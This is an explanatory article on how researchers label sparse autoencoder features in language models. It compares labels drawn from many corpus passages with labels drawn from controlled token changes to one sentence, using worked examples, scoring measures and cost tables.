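# Labelling sparse autoencoder features from many prompts or from one varied sentence

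## What a feature is and what its label has to say

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on a language model's internal states to break them into simpler parts. Each part is a *feature*, a unit that is zero on most text and positive on some of it. An SAE can have thousands or even millions of features, which start out unnamed. A person, or more often another language model, has to work out what activates each feature and describe it in a short *label*.

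The two broad ways to label a feature are to compare many different passages on which it is active and to change a single sentence one token at a time. These methods can produce different labels for the same feature because of what a feature computes and what kind of claim a label is.

### Tokens, hidden states and neurons

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. A common word like "stop" is usually one token, while a contraction like "don't" is often two. At each layer, the model computes a vector of $d$ numbers for every token, called the token's *hidden state*. In two small models studied in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023), $d$ was 512 and 1,024. Many papers call these vectors activations, but "hidden state" is less ambiguous because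 "activation" also means the single number that a feature takes.

Most neurons, the individual units of a layer, don't stand for one recognisable thing. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a one-layer model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Such neurons are called *polysemantic*. According to *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), those in the first neuron layer of a transformer, the standard design for language models, are often extremely polysemantic.

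The leading explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more things than it has neurons by using a different combination of neurons for each thing, with the combinations overlapping. This works as long as each thing is rare, because rare things seldom occur together and so the overlap seldom causes confusion.

Superposition may not be the only cause of neurons that are hard to read. Bricken and colleagues give a toy example with one on/off neuron and four equally likely situations, A to D, each with its own correct next token. If the neuron is on only for A, the model gets A right and guesses among three tokens the rest of the time, for an average loss of $\tfrac{3}{4}\ln 3$, about 0.8. If the neuron is on for both A and B, the model always guesses between two tokens, and the loss is lower, at $\ln 2$, about 0.7. Training a model to predict text therefore doesn't guarantee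 readable neurons, even without superposition.

### What the autoencoder computes

An SAE takes one hidden state $h$ and does two things with it. The encoder turns it into a longer vector $f(h)$ with $m$ entries, where $m$ is much larger than $d$. The decoder tries to rebuild $h$ from that longer vector:

$$f(h) = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{h} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f(h) + b_{\text{dec}}$$

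The function $\sigma$ removes negative values. The simplest choice is the ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Entry $i$ of $f(h)$ is the value of feature $i$. Row $i$ of $W_{\text{enc}}$ is the feature's encoder direction, the pattern in the hidden state that raises its value. Column $i$ of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is its decoder direction, the vector the feature adds to the reconstruction when it is active.

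Training adjusts the weights to make the following loss small:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert f(h) \rVert_1$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sum of all the feature values, so every active feature adds to the loss. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) explains that without this penalty, the network could rebuild its input and disentangle nothing. The penalty pushes the network to use only a few features at a time, and a feature lowers the total loss only if it captures a recurring pattern. If $\lambda$ is too high, the SAE discards information and reconstructs its input less accurately.

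The penalty also shrinks every value toward zero, which is partly why Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) dropped it in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*. Their TopK version keeps the $k$ largest values and sets the rest to zero. Another version, JumpReLU, gives each feature a learned threshold and outputs zero below it. With any of these methods, very few features are active at once. In the SAEs that Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) examined in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, fewer than 60 features were active at once, even though one of the SAEs had about 131,000.

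Sparsity encourages readable features but does not guarantee them. Gao and colleagues describe an extreme case, an infinitely wide SAE with one active feature at a time. It could reconstruct everything perfectly by spreading its features densely over the space of hidden states, but it would have no structure worth studying. The loss has no term for meaning, so someone has to work out afterwards what a feature means, if anything, and they can get it wrong.

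### A feature's activation at one position

Let $x_1, \dots, x_T$ be the tokens of a text and $h_t$ the hidden state at position $t$. The *activation* of feature $i$ at position $t$ is entry $i$ of $f(h_t)$, a non-negative number. A feature has one activation per token, not one per text. When researchers say that a passage activates a feature, they usually mean that the feature's activation is above zero, or above some threshold, on at least one token in the passage.

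Models such as GPT and Gemma work from left to right. Because the model learns to predict each token from the ones before it, it masks out later positions, and the hidden state at position $t$ depends only on $x_1, \dots, x_t$, as Mallagundla and Patel (2026), in *Train on prefill, monitor at decode*, set out. The same must hold for anything the SAE computes from that hidden state:

$$a_i(t) = F_i(x_t;\; x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

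So a feature is a function that takes a token and its preceding context and returns a number. Take the sentence "Please don't stop the music". The activation at "stop" is exactly what it would be if the sentence ended there. Swapping "the music" for "talking" cannot alter it. Swapping "don't" for "to" can, and so can removing "Please". (This holds for tokens and not for letters. Adding "ping" to "stop" may produce a different token at that position, which is a change to $x_t$ itself.)

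A label that describes a feature as responding to later text is therefore wrong if we take it literally. For example, no feature can respond to "stop" because a noun comes next. It may look that way, since the earlier words make some continuations more likely than others. Paulo and colleagues found a feature that is active where the likely next words have to do with reputation, but the text up to that point is still what raises its activation.

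Features vary a lot in how much they depend on the preceding context. *Tokenized SAEs* (2025) found that 76% of the features in an SAE for layer 8 of GPT-2 were active on at least one token by itself. This test can miss context effects, because a feature that is active on a lone token may still respond differently to that token inside a sentence.

Whether a feature is active can depend on the context as well as the token. Cunningham and colleagues found one feature that is active on the apostrophe in words like "don't", "won't" and "wouldn't", and another that is active on the apostrophe in "I'll", "we'll" and "they'll". For this reason, *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) instructs the labelling model to look at the words before the marked tokens as well as the tokens themselves.

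### A label is a hypothesis about that function

Nobody can list the value of $F_i$ for every possible token and context. A label summarizes the function in a few words. It also applies to texts its author has not looked at, so it is a hypothesis that further texts can refute.

Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, turn this into something testable. They treat a label $E$ as standing for a set of strings, and they read it as the claim that the unit is active on all of those strings and on no others. Two kinds of error are then possible, and two measures capture them. For a set $Q$ of test texts, with $a(q)$ for the activation on text $q$:

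$$\text{precision} = \frac{\#\{q \in Q : q \text{ fits } E \text{ and } a(q) > 0\}}{\#\{q \in Q : q \text{ fits } E\}}$$

$$\text{recall} = \frac{\#\{q \in Q : q \text{ fits } E \text{ and } a(q) > 0\}}{\#\{q \in Q : a(q) > 0\}}$$

A label that is too broad has low precision because many of the texts that fit it do not activate the feature. If the label is too narrow, it leaves out texts that activate the feature, so recall is low.

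A standard example from the research group EleutherAI is a feature that is active on the word "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The example goes back to *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023), whose contributions section credits Leo Gao with discovering a "don't stop" neuron and with first noticing that the explanations were too broad. Gao and colleagues later retold the case with "don't stop" and "can't stop". EleutherAI's version is the most convenient for comparing labels. The sentences and activations below are invented.

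| Text (activation at the last word) | Invented activation | Fits "the word stop" | Fits "stop after don't" | Fits "stop after don't or won't" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Please don't stop | 8.2 | yes | yes | yes |
| If you don't stop | 7.5 | yes | yes | yes |
| They won't stop | 6.8 | yes | no | yes |
| The rain won't stop | 7.1 | yes | no | yes |
| We had to stop | 0 | yes | no | no |
| Meet me at the bus stop | 0 | yes | no | no |
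| Please don't leave | 0 | no | no | no |
| They won't wait | 0 | no | no | no |

The label "the word stop" fits six texts, and the feature is active on four of them, so the label's precision is 4/6, or 0.67. Its recall is 1 because it fits all four texts on which the feature is active. "Stop after don't" has a precision of 1 because the feature is active on both texts it fits, but its recall is 0.5 because it fits only two of the four active texts. "Stop after don't or won't" has a precision and recall of 1.

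These figures depend on the sentences in the table as well as on the labels. Adding ten more sentences like "We had to stop" would lower the precision of "the word stop" to 4/16 and leave its recall at 1. A test set with few such sentences will therefore make a broad label look more precise. Gao and colleagues make this criticism of the automated score that Bills and colleagues proposed. The score depends heavily on recall, and they report that a label covering every "stop" scored well on it.

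Even a label that scores perfectly on the table may be wrong. "Stop after a negated verb" also fits the first four rows and none of the others. It differs from the third label only on texts that the table lacks, such as "I can't stop", so we can only choose between them by testing the feature on such a text.

A label's score also depends on what counts as active. Suppose "We never stop" gave an activation of 0.9 (also invented). Huang and colleagues count any activation above zero, and by that rule the third label would now miss one active text in five. If the cut-off were half the highest activation in the table, the label would miss nothing. Neither rule is obviously right, but anyone comparing two published scores should check which rule was used for each.

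All of this treats a label as a yes-or-no test, although $F_i$ returns a number. Paulo and colleagues defend the simplification on the grounds that a feature is at zero almost everywhere, so knowing when it is active accounts for most of the variation in its values. That seems reasonable to me for measuring where a feature is active, but it does not explain why "Please don't stop" should score higher than "They won't stop".

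Huang and colleagues tested 300 labels that GPT-4 had written for neurons in GPT-2 XL, all from the small group that had scored best on the automated measure. The labels covered text that did not activate the neurons and missed text that did, with average precision of 0.64 and average recall of 0.50. For example, a neuron labelled "days of the week" was active on a sentence with "Wednesday" but inactive on one with "Thursday", and it was also active on a word in a sentence about Philadelphia. The figures do not carry over to SAE features, but the same method can be used to test their labels.

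### Two ways to arrive at a label

In the *multi-prompt method*, researchers run a large body of text through the model, record the feature's activation at every token, and pull out passages where the feature is active, often those with the highest activations. They then look for what the activating tokens and their contexts have in common. *Mapping LLMs with Sparse Autoencoders* (Hussein, Raval and colleagues, 2025) describes this as a common approach, with a language model doing the comparing.

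The *single-prompt method* starts from one text, such as "Please don't stop". Researchers change one token, run the model again, and record how the feature's activation changes. They might replace "don't" with "won't" or "to", or replace "stop" with other words. They base the label on which replacements affect the activation.

"Multi-prompt" and "single-prompt" are descriptive names, not established terms. In papers, the multi-prompt method is described with the terms max-activating examples, top activations or activating contexts, and the single-prompt method with token substitution, templates or probing. *From Input to Output* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) combines both in one system and calls them "corpus-derived activation examples" and "short-context token probing". The latter puts vocabulary tokens into templates such as "The {token}". This use of "probing" differs from the more common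 one, which is training a small classifier on hidden states.

Their names for the two kinds of error can also mislead. "Activation coverage" is the share of prompts written to fit the label that activate the feature, so it measures precision, though the name suggests recall. "Boundary rejection" is the share of near misses on which the feature stays inactive, and a label that is too narrow tends to score badly on it.

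## Labelling a feature by comparing many prompts

People using the multi-prompt method don't need to guess in advance what a feature responds to. They base the label on the passages that activate the feature, so they can find that it responds to something nobody would have thought to test.

Bricken and colleagues did not expect to find hundreds of features for the word "the". One of their larger SAEs had more than a hundred that responded mainly to "the", each in a different kind of text, such as mathematics. A researcher who started from a guess would have had little reason to try "the" in a maths paper.

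The passages are also real text, close to what the model learned to predict, so they show how the feature behaves in ordinary use. The method also takes little compute per feature, because the SAE gives a value for every feature for each token the model processes. One run over a large corpus therefore provides evidence on all of them, while a sentence chosen to test one feature leaves nearly all the others at zero.

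A separate argument for reading the passages with the highest activations first is that the largest activations affect the model's behaviour most. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) make this argument in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, where they trained SAEs on Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model from Anthropic. They usually present a feature through its top-activating examples, which they regard as its most extreme cases. Bricken and colleagues can make a strong case for the argument in their one-layer model, where a feature's effect on the output is roughly proportional to its activation. They concede that for larger models it rests on conjecture and rules of thumb.

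### From a corpus to a label

Researchers first choose which text to run through the model. Paulo and colleagues used 10 million tokens from RedPajama-v2, a public collection of web text, in chunks of 256 tokens. Templeton and colleagues used two public datasets that contain none of the chat-style text on which Anthropic had fine-tuned Claude, and they warn that their examples may not clearly show features related to such conversations.

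Next, the researchers run the model and the SAE over the corpus and store the nonzero activations. An SAE with 131,072 features produces about 1.3 trillion values over 10 million tokens, but fewer than 60 features are active per token, so the researchers need to store fewer than 600 million values. They store each value with its feature number and token position so that they can later look up every place where a given feature was active.

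To rank passages for feature $i$, they can give each passage $p$ the highest activation that the feature reaches anywhere in it:

$$A_i(p) = \max_{t \in p} a_i(t)$$

They sort the passages by this number and keep those at the top. Templeton and colleagues pick their published examples from a feature's top 20 passages.

Web text contains many near-duplicates, which have to be removed because twenty copies of one cookie notice are no better as evidence than one. Bricken and colleagues took only ten tokens from each context for their displays, which limits how much any one document can contribute, and they removed repeated examples before asking a language model for labels.

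The researchers then cut each passage down to a window around the active tokens. Bricken and colleagues show four tokens on either side, and Paulo and colleagues use passages of 32 tokens. A short window is quick to read but can leave out the text that activated the feature. For example, a 32-token passage can't include a trigger 50 tokens before the active token. Paulo and colleagues expect their labels to miss such features and leave them for later work.

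The researchers highlight the active tokens in the window and note how strong each activation is. They line the passages up on those tokens and compare the tokens, the words before them, and the topic or format of the text. The words after an active token cannot have raised its activation, but they may be clues to what the feature helps the model predict.

The pattern the passages share becomes the proposed label. To check it, the researchers look at passages with weaker activations, where the pattern may change. They also look at passages that fit the label but have zero activation. If there are many, the label is too broad.

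### The "stop" feature in five passages

Suppose the corpus run returns these five passages for the feature that is active on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The passages and activations are invented, and the researcher does not yet know what the feature responds to.

| Activation | Text before | Active token | Text after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8.4 | Whatever happens, don't | stop | the tape. |
| 8.1 | The baby won't | stop | crying at night. |
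| 7.9 | If you don't | stop | feeding the pigeons, |
| 7.6 | My old laptop won't | stop | restarting. |
| 7.4 | Trains on this line don't | stop | at Ashby on Sundays. |

The active token in every row is "stop", and it always follows "don't" or "won't". The earlier text has little in common across the rows. The first passage is a command, and the others are about a baby, pigeons, a laptop and trains. In the last row, "stop" means to call at a station, so the feature does not seem to depend on "stop" meaning to give something up.

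At least three labels fit these rows: "the word stop", "stop after don't or won't" and "stop after a negative contraction". The five passages cannot show which is right because every "stop" in them follows "don't" or "won't".

So the researcher looks further down the ranking and finds "Don't ever stop" at 2.9 and "Won't you please stop" at 2.2. The feature evidently still responds, though more weakly, when a word or two separates the contraction from "stop". The researcher then searches the corpus for uses of "stop" where the feature's activation is zero, and finds "the bus stop on Mill Lane", "we had to stop for petrol" and "I can't stop laughing". The first two rule out the label "the word stop". The third counts against "stop after a negative contraction", which leaves "stop after don't or won't".

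This search worked because "can't stop" is a common phrase. If the deciding phrase were rare, the corpus might not contain it, and the researcher would have to write a sentence containing it.

### Feature dashboards

Researchers usually read such passages on a dashboard, a page that gathers the evidence for one feature. The dashboards that Bricken and colleagues published show passages from several activation levels. They also show which next tokens the feature makes more or less likely, and how the model's predictions change without the feature.

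Neuronpedia is a public website with dashboards of this kind for SAEs trained on several models. One of its labelling methods gives a language model the 24 tokens around each of the feature's highest activations, the most activating token, and the ten tokens that the feature most promotes as the next token. Some dashboards also show the reasoning behind a label. For one feature, the examples included "Silence" in "The Silence of the Lambs", and the language model's reasoning included the possible label "first word of titles". That label would not cover this example, because "Silence" is the second word of the title.

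Sometimes the passages have no obvious pattern. For another feature on Neuronpedia, the most activating tokens were "itt", "of", "to", "Q", "Sho" and "Pak". The language model first suggested that the feature activated on the beginnings of phrases or names, then began re-evaluating. A label produced this way may read as smoothly as any other, which is one reason to test labels on text that wasn't used to write them.

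### Rating and testing by hand

In 2023, Bricken and colleagues trusted human judgement more than any automatic measure of whether a feature made sense. Adam Jermyn, a co-author, rated a random set of features and neurons blind. The team divided each unit's activations into 11 evenly spaced bands between zero and the maximum and sampled examples from all of them, because a neuron that responds to several unrelated things can look consistent in its top examples.

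For each unit, Jermyn first formed an interpretation from the activations and the next tokens that the unit promoted. He then gave it up to 3 points for his confidence in it, up to 5 for how well the highlighted tokens fitted, up to 3 for how well the promoted next tokens fitted, and up to 3 for how specific it was. He added a point if some of the next tokens did not fit but clearly had a different size of effect from those that did. The maximum was still 14, because this point was available only when the interpretation had already lost marks for the next tokens.

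He scored 412 bands from 162 features and neurons. The median neuron scored 0, meaning he could not form a hypothesis about it. The median score for the features' bands was 12, and the authors considered anything above 8 quite interpretable. The interpretations fitted bands with higher activations better than those with lower ones.

The scores came from a single rater who had helped write the rubric. The team had also excluded 460 of the SAE's 4,096 features because they were never or almost never active. Still, a gap of 12 points out of 14 is hard to attribute to one person's taste. Labour is a more serious limit, since 162 units are a tiny sample compared with the thousands or millions of features in an SAE.

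Bricken and colleagues tested a few labels much more strictly. They chose features whose labels a computer can check without understanding the text, such as "Arabic script". Arabic characters occupy known blocks of Unicode, the standard that gives every character a number. For a string $s$, the team calculated how much likelier it is in Arabic text than in the corpus as a whole:

$$\log \frac{P(s \mid \text{Arabic})}{P(s)} = \log \frac{P(\text{Arabic} \mid s)}{P(\text{Arabic})}$$

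The two sides are equal by Bayes' rule. On the right, $P(\text{Arabic} \mid s)$ is 1 if every character is Arabic and $10^{-10}$ if any is not. About 0.13% of the training tokens were in Arabic script. Using that share for $P(\text{Arabic})$, an all-Arabic string scores about 6.6 and a string with a Latin letter about −16, so in practice the test gives a clear yes or no. (Tokens that are only part of a character need a separate estimate.)

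Of the tokens on which the feature was active, 81% were in Arabic script. The share was 25% where the feature was barely active and 98% where its activation was above 5. Bricken and colleagues call this share the feature's specificity. It is also the label's recall when the label is used to predict where the feature is active.

The label "Arabic script" is a little too broad, because the SAE divides Arabic script among several features. The feature stayed at zero on five examples of the prefix "al-", the Arabic for "the", and another Arabic feature was active in exactly those places. When a character took up two tokens, the feature was typically active only on the second. Over 40 million tokens, the correlation between the feature's activation and the Arabic score was 0.74.

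The same test on a feature for base64, a way of writing computer data as letters and digits, gave a correlation of only 0.38. Bricken and colleagues attributed most of the low correlation to their formula, which also counted hexadecimal strings, written with only the digits 0 to 9 and the letters A to F. A different feature responded to those strings. For a DNA feature, the correlation was 0.8. In nearly all the displayed examples where the feature and the formula disagreed, the text was DNA and the formula had missed it, for instance because of a space between groups of letters. A low correlation can therefore come from a poor formula, even when the label in words is right.

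Few labels can be defined by a set of characters. For more abstract labels, Templeton and colleagues wrote a rubric in 2024 for how well a feature's description matched a piece of text. They had Claude 3 Opus apply it to about 1,000 activations per feature and checked some of the ratings by hand. Paulo and colleagues later used a similar scale with human raters. The lowest level on their scale meant that the label was unrelated to the text, and the highest meant that it described the activation of the tokens.

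Templeton and colleagues report these ratings for four features, labelled the Golden Gate Bridge, brain sciences, transit infrastructure and popular tourist attractions. Opus rated the strongly activating texts as highly consistent with the labels, but weakly activating texts fitted less well. For example, the bridge feature was weakly active on other San Francisco landmarks, and the transit feature on instructions about which holes to run a part through. Templeton and colleagues chose these four features because their meaning was straightforward, so the ratings are not evidence about a typical feature.

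The rubric also measured only recall, because it started from texts that activated the feature and checked whether the label fitted them. Measuring precision requires starting from texts that fit the label, and Templeton and colleagues found it hard to produce such texts without bias. As a basic check, they took the opening sentence of Wikipedia's article on the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages. In each language, the bridge feature had the highest average activation of any feature.

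The top examples from the corpus weren't enough to settle one feature's label, so the researchers also tested it on texts they chose themselves. The feature was active on the misspelt variable "rihgt" in a Python program and might have been a typo detector, but it stayed inactive on typos in English prose. It was active on similar bugs in two other programming languages and on a division by zero, so they settled on errors in code as the label.

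### Explain, simulate, score

Bills and colleagues had by then automated both the labelling and the checking, for neurons rather than SAE features. Their method has a loop of three steps. An explainer, GPT-4, receives passages with the neuron's activation at each token and writes a label. A simulator, also GPT-4, receives the label and some other passages, without the activations, and predicts how strongly the neuron responds at each token. The score is the correlation between the predicted activations $\hat a(t)$ and the real ones:

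$$\text{score} = \operatorname{corr}\big(\hat a(t),\, a(t)\big)$$

A score of 1 means the predictions rise and fall exactly in step with the activations, and 0 means they are unrelated. In later terminology, the simulator is one kind of scorer.

Bills and colleagues ran this loop on all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL. Just over 1,000 labels (about 0.3%) scored 0.8 or more, and the vast majority scored poorly. Scores improved with a stronger explainer, and also when GPT-4 proposed possible counterexamples and then revised its label using the neuron's activations on them. Huang and colleagues audited some of the best-scoring labels and found that even a high score was limited evidence for a label.

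Cunningham and colleagues applied the loop to SAE features in a small model. They printed the results for the first five features of one SAE, in the arbitrary order in which they happened to be stored, so these were not hand-picked:

| Label written by GPT-4 (shortened) | Score |
|---|---|
| Parts of people's names, especially last names | 0.33 |
| Actions performed by a subject or object | −0.11 |
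| The letter "W" and words beginning with it | 0.55 |
| The number "5", and more weakly some names and nouns | 0.57 |
| Legal terms and court case references | 0.19 |

The label about actions made predictions worse, and it is also the vaguest. Cunningham and colleagues mention that the language models of the time sometimes missed patterns that lay in the previous or next token and not in the active token itself. The "stop" feature has such a pattern, because its active token is always "stop" and the informative text comes before it.

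This error was hard to catch because researchers typically tested a label on a mix of top-activating and random passages, partly to save money. Such a mix contains hardly any uses of "stop" without "don't" or "won't" before it.

Bricken and colleagues designed their version to avoid this. They gave Claude 2, their explainer, 49 examples for each feature. Ten came from the highest band of activation, two from each of 12 other bands, and five were random. In the remaining ten, the feature's top tokens appeared in other contexts. For the "stop" feature, these would include passages like "the bus stop on Mill Lane". The scoring set of 60 examples contained 20 of this kind, so a label that named the token and ignored the context would lose points.

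By this measure, too, features did much better than neurons. But as a control, Bricken and colleagues randomly shuffled the weights of their language model, which erased what it had learned, and trained an SAE on the result. This SAE got a higher median score than the one trained on the real model. Many of its features responded to only one token, which made them very easy to describe and predict. A high score is therefore evidence that a label predicts the activations, but not that the feature reflects anything the model learned. When Jermyn rated the features by hand, those from the real model scored higher.

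### Labelling at scale

Simulation needs a prediction for every token, which takes a lot of compute when there are millions of features. Paulo and colleagues built an open-source pipeline with tests that need less, and ran it on SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 9B and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B.

In their corpus run, one pass did not yield passages for every feature. In the Gemma SAE with 131,072 features per layer, an average of 15% of the features, or nearly 20,000 per layer, were never active in the 10 million tokens, which left no passages to read for them. Altogether, 30% were active 200 times or fewer. In the smaller Gemma SAE, with about 16,000 features, only around 10% were active fewer than 200 times.

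Some of the silent features were silent because of the text used to test them. With chunks of 1,024 tokens, the length used in training the SAE, only 5% were never active. With chunks of 256 tokens from the Pile, a dataset closer to the SAE's training data, the figure was 1%. Templeton and colleagues called a feature "dead" if it was never active in a sample of 10 million tokens, which was true of 65% of the features in their largest SAE. A sample of this size is too small to distinguish a feature that never activates from one whose trigger turns up once in 100 million tokens.

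For each feature with enough activity, Paulo and colleagues showed Llama 3.1 70B 40 passages of 32 tokens. They marked the active tokens, listed their activation strengths after each passage, and asked for a short description of the pattern. Using 40 passages instead of 10 raised the scores by about 0.03, and using 60 did not raise them further. Asking the explainer to reason step by step took longer and made no significant difference. On a set of 100 features, labels by Llama 70B, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and human annotators scored similarly on the two main tests, while labels by a smaller Llama model scored lower.

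The first of those tests is *detection*. The scorer, another language model, reads the label and a passage and decides whether the feature is active anywhere in the passage. In the second test, *fuzzing*, some tokens in the passage carry marks, and the scorer decides whether the marked tokens fit the label. The test set for each feature has 100 passages on which it is active, ten from each tenth of its activation range, and 100 on which it is not. Neuronpedia calculates its fuzzing score as the average of two rates:

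$$\text{score} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\frac{\text{correct yes answers}}{\text{active passages}} + \frac{\text{correct no answers}}{\text{inactive passages}}\right)$$

A scorer that always answers yes gets 0.5, and so, on average, does one that guesses.

The median score for the large Gemma SAE was 0.76 on fuzzing and 0.74 on detection, while labels assigned to features at random scored 0.51 on both. The best SAE, with 262,000 features for Llama, reached 0.81 and 0.83. Labels for Gemma's neurons scored 0.62 and 0.59, even after the team kept only the 32 most active neurons at each token to make them sparser. A typical SAE label is clearly informative, but the scorer still misjudges about a quarter of the passages for Gemma.

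Fuzzing and detection scores can differ sharply, and the difference can show what is wrong with a label. One feature's label, about verbs that link a subject to additional information, described the right kind of token but was too vague about the context. It scored 0.90 on fuzzing and 0.43 on detection. The scorer could match a marked "is" to the label, but without the marks it could not identify which passages activated the feature, because linking verbs are so common.

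Neither test reliably catches an overly broad label like "the word stop". If one of the 100 inactive passages contains "bus stop", the broad label scores $\tfrac{1}{2}(1 + 0.99) = 0.995$ on detection, almost the same as the correct label. If 50 of them contained "stop" in other contexts, it would score 0.75. Paulo and colleagues acknowledge that random inactive passages cannot show whether a feature responds to a token everywhere or only in certain contexts. They suggest drawing harder passages from features with similar decoder directions, but their main scores do not include this step.

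They also checked the tests against people, who rated how well 81 labels fitted about 700 passages. Fuzzing agreed best with the human ratings, with a rank correlation of 0.69, followed by simulation at 0.60 and detection at 0.59. Two other measures agreed much less. One, *surprisal*, tests whether a label makes a passage easier for a language model to predict, and it reached 0.34. The other, *embedding*, compares the label and the passage as vectors of meaning, and it reached 0.32. (A further score, for labels that describe a feature's effect on the output, answers a different question.)

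The main reason for using the new tests was cost. These are the authors' estimates for scoring each label on 100 passages, at the prices of the time:

| Scoring method | Input tokens per feature | Per 100,000 features, Llama 70B | Per 100,000 features, Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 17,000 | $588 | $5,500 |
| Fuzzing | 19,600 | $676 | $6,200 |
| Simulation, all tokens at once | 104,900 | $3,600 | $31,500 |
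| Simulation, token by token | 496,900 | $18,700 | $219,100 |

Embedding scores cost only about $50 per 100,000 features because a much smaller model can compute them. The cheaper form of simulation needs a model's probabilities for the prompt's tokens. The companies behind the leading closed models did not provide these, so anyone using those models had to pay for the token-by-token form.

Writing the labels costs less than any of the language-model tests. Paulo and colleagues estimate $200 for a million features, which looks low beside their own table. The table implies a price of about $0.34 per million tokens for Llama 70B, and at that price the 40 passages alone would cost about $435 for a million features. Even so, scoring the labels by detection would cost more than ten times as much as writing them.

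### Top examples or the whole range

Paulo and colleagues compared three ways of choosing which passages to show the explainer, using more than 500 features. The figures are median scores.

| Passages shown to the explainer | Fuzzing | Detection | Embedding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest activations only | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| Random active passages | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| Equal numbers from each part of the range | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.68 |

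Labels from the top examples did a little worse on fuzzing and detection and a little better on embedding. These differences are small next to the variation between features (the middle half of the features spans about 0.2 on each test), but the pattern behind them is clearer. Labels from top examples tend to be short and specific. They exclude inactive passages better but have lower recall, missing more of the active passages, especially where the activation is weak. A test that used only top-activating passages would not show this, and Paulo and colleagues point out that many earlier evaluations used such passages both to write labels and to test them.

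One example is a feature for "buffer" and similar words. The explainer's label based on the top passages described the concept of a buffer as something that separates or protects. Its label based on the whole range also included "buff" and "Buffy", as in the television series. The first label scored 0.80 on fuzzing and 0.74 on detection, and the second scored 0.95 and 0.93. A person reading only the top passages would have thought the feature represented a concept, but it seems to depend at least partly on spelling.

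For another feature, the wider sample made the label worse. The top passages were about food, often leftovers, and the label from them scored 0.89 on both fuzzing and detection. When the explainer was given passages from the whole range, it described tokens near prepositions and articles. That label scored 0.57 on fuzzing and 0.54 on detection, hardly better than chance.

In both cases, scoring identified the better label, which came from the whole range of activations in one case and from the top activations in the other. Since writing a label takes little compute, a researcher can have the explainer write one from each kind of sample and keep whichever scores higher, though this means running the tests twice.

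## Labelling a feature by varying one sentence

The single-prompt method is a controlled experiment. Apart from rounding, the model computes the same hidden states every time it receives the same tokens, so there is no need to average over repeated runs. If changing one token makes the activation fall from 7 to 0, that change caused the fall, because the rest of the text is the same.

In a corpus of ordinary writing, "won't stop" turns up in complaints, in informal prose, and after subjects like "the baby" or "the car alarm". If the passages that activate a feature most strongly share the wording, the tone and the kind of subject, a reader can't tell which of these the feature depends on. A researcher can test the wording by keeping the complaint and the subject "the baby" and changing only "won't" to "can't".

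In linguistics, a *minimal pair* is two texts that differ in one controlled respect, usually one word. If a feature is active on only one of them, the other is an unusually good negative example because the texts are so similar. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a critical survey, distinguishes labels based only on selected activating examples from labels tested on hard negatives and counterexamples. Researchers can use minimal pairs to write their own hard negatives, even when the corpus has none.

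Han, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *SAGE*, report a real feature much like the invented "stop" feature. It comes from a transcoder for the model Qwen3-4B. A transcoder is a close relative of an SAE that learns to predict a layer's output from its input. Neuronpedia had labelled the feature as English negative contractions using "n't". GPT-5 proposed its own labels from ten top-activating passages, then wrote new texts to test them. The feature had zero activation on the tests with "won't" and "don't", so Neuronpedia's label was wrong about two of the most common contractions in English. The final label was the "'t" in "can't", with occasional activation elsewhere, so the boundary isn't perfectly sharp.

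They tested another feature by keeping the word "lock" and changing the text around it. Neuronpedia had labelled this feature as multithreading synchronization, the techniques that keep parallel parts of a program from interfering with each other. The feature was active on locks in Python, C++ and Java code but not on "He turned the lock on the door." From the old label, a reader could have expected the feature to be either active or inactive on that sentence.

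### Ways to change a sentence

Suppose a feature is active at position $t$ of a text $x$. Researchers can change the token at position $k \le t$ and measure the activation at $t$ again.

*Deletion* removes the token. It is the simplest change, but it also moves every later token one place to the left and puts the removed token's neighbours side by side. If the activation falls, the cause may be the missing token or the new arrangement.

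*Masking* puts a special padding token in the same place, which keeps the length of the text and the position of every other token. The padding token carries no ordinary meaning, so masking is a way of asking whether the original token matters at all. Foote, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *N2G*, define the importance of a token as the fraction of the activation that disappears when they mask it:

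$$I_k = 1 - \frac{a_t(x_{k \to \text{pad}})}{a_t(x)}$$

Here $x_{k \to \text{pad}}$ is the text with padding at position $k$. The importance is 1 if masking reduces the feature's activation to zero and 0 if the activation doesn't change. It is negative if the activation rises, which can happen when the original token was suppressing the feature. The formula only works for texts on which the feature is active, because otherwise it divides by zero.

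*Substitution* puts another real token, $v$, in the slot. Its effect is the difference between the two activations:

$$\Delta_k(v) = a_t(x_{k \to v}) - a_t(x)$$

A negative effect means that the activation fell. Masking can show that "won" matters in "won't stop", but only substitution can show that replacing it with "don" would preserve the activation and replacing it with "can" would not. The replacement should have as many tokens as the original, or the rest of the sentence will shift position, as it does after a deletion.

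A substitution shows which token caused a change but not which property of that token mattered. "Can" differs from "won" in spelling, in meaning and in how often it appears before "stop". To find out which difference matters, the researcher has to try other words that share some of these properties but not others.

*Shortening the context* removes tokens from the left to find the shortest stretch of text that still activates the feature. The researcher starts with the active token alone and adds the preceding tokens one by one until the activation is at least, say, half its original value:

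$$a_t(x_s, \dots, x_t) \ge \tfrac{1}{2}\, a_t(x)$$

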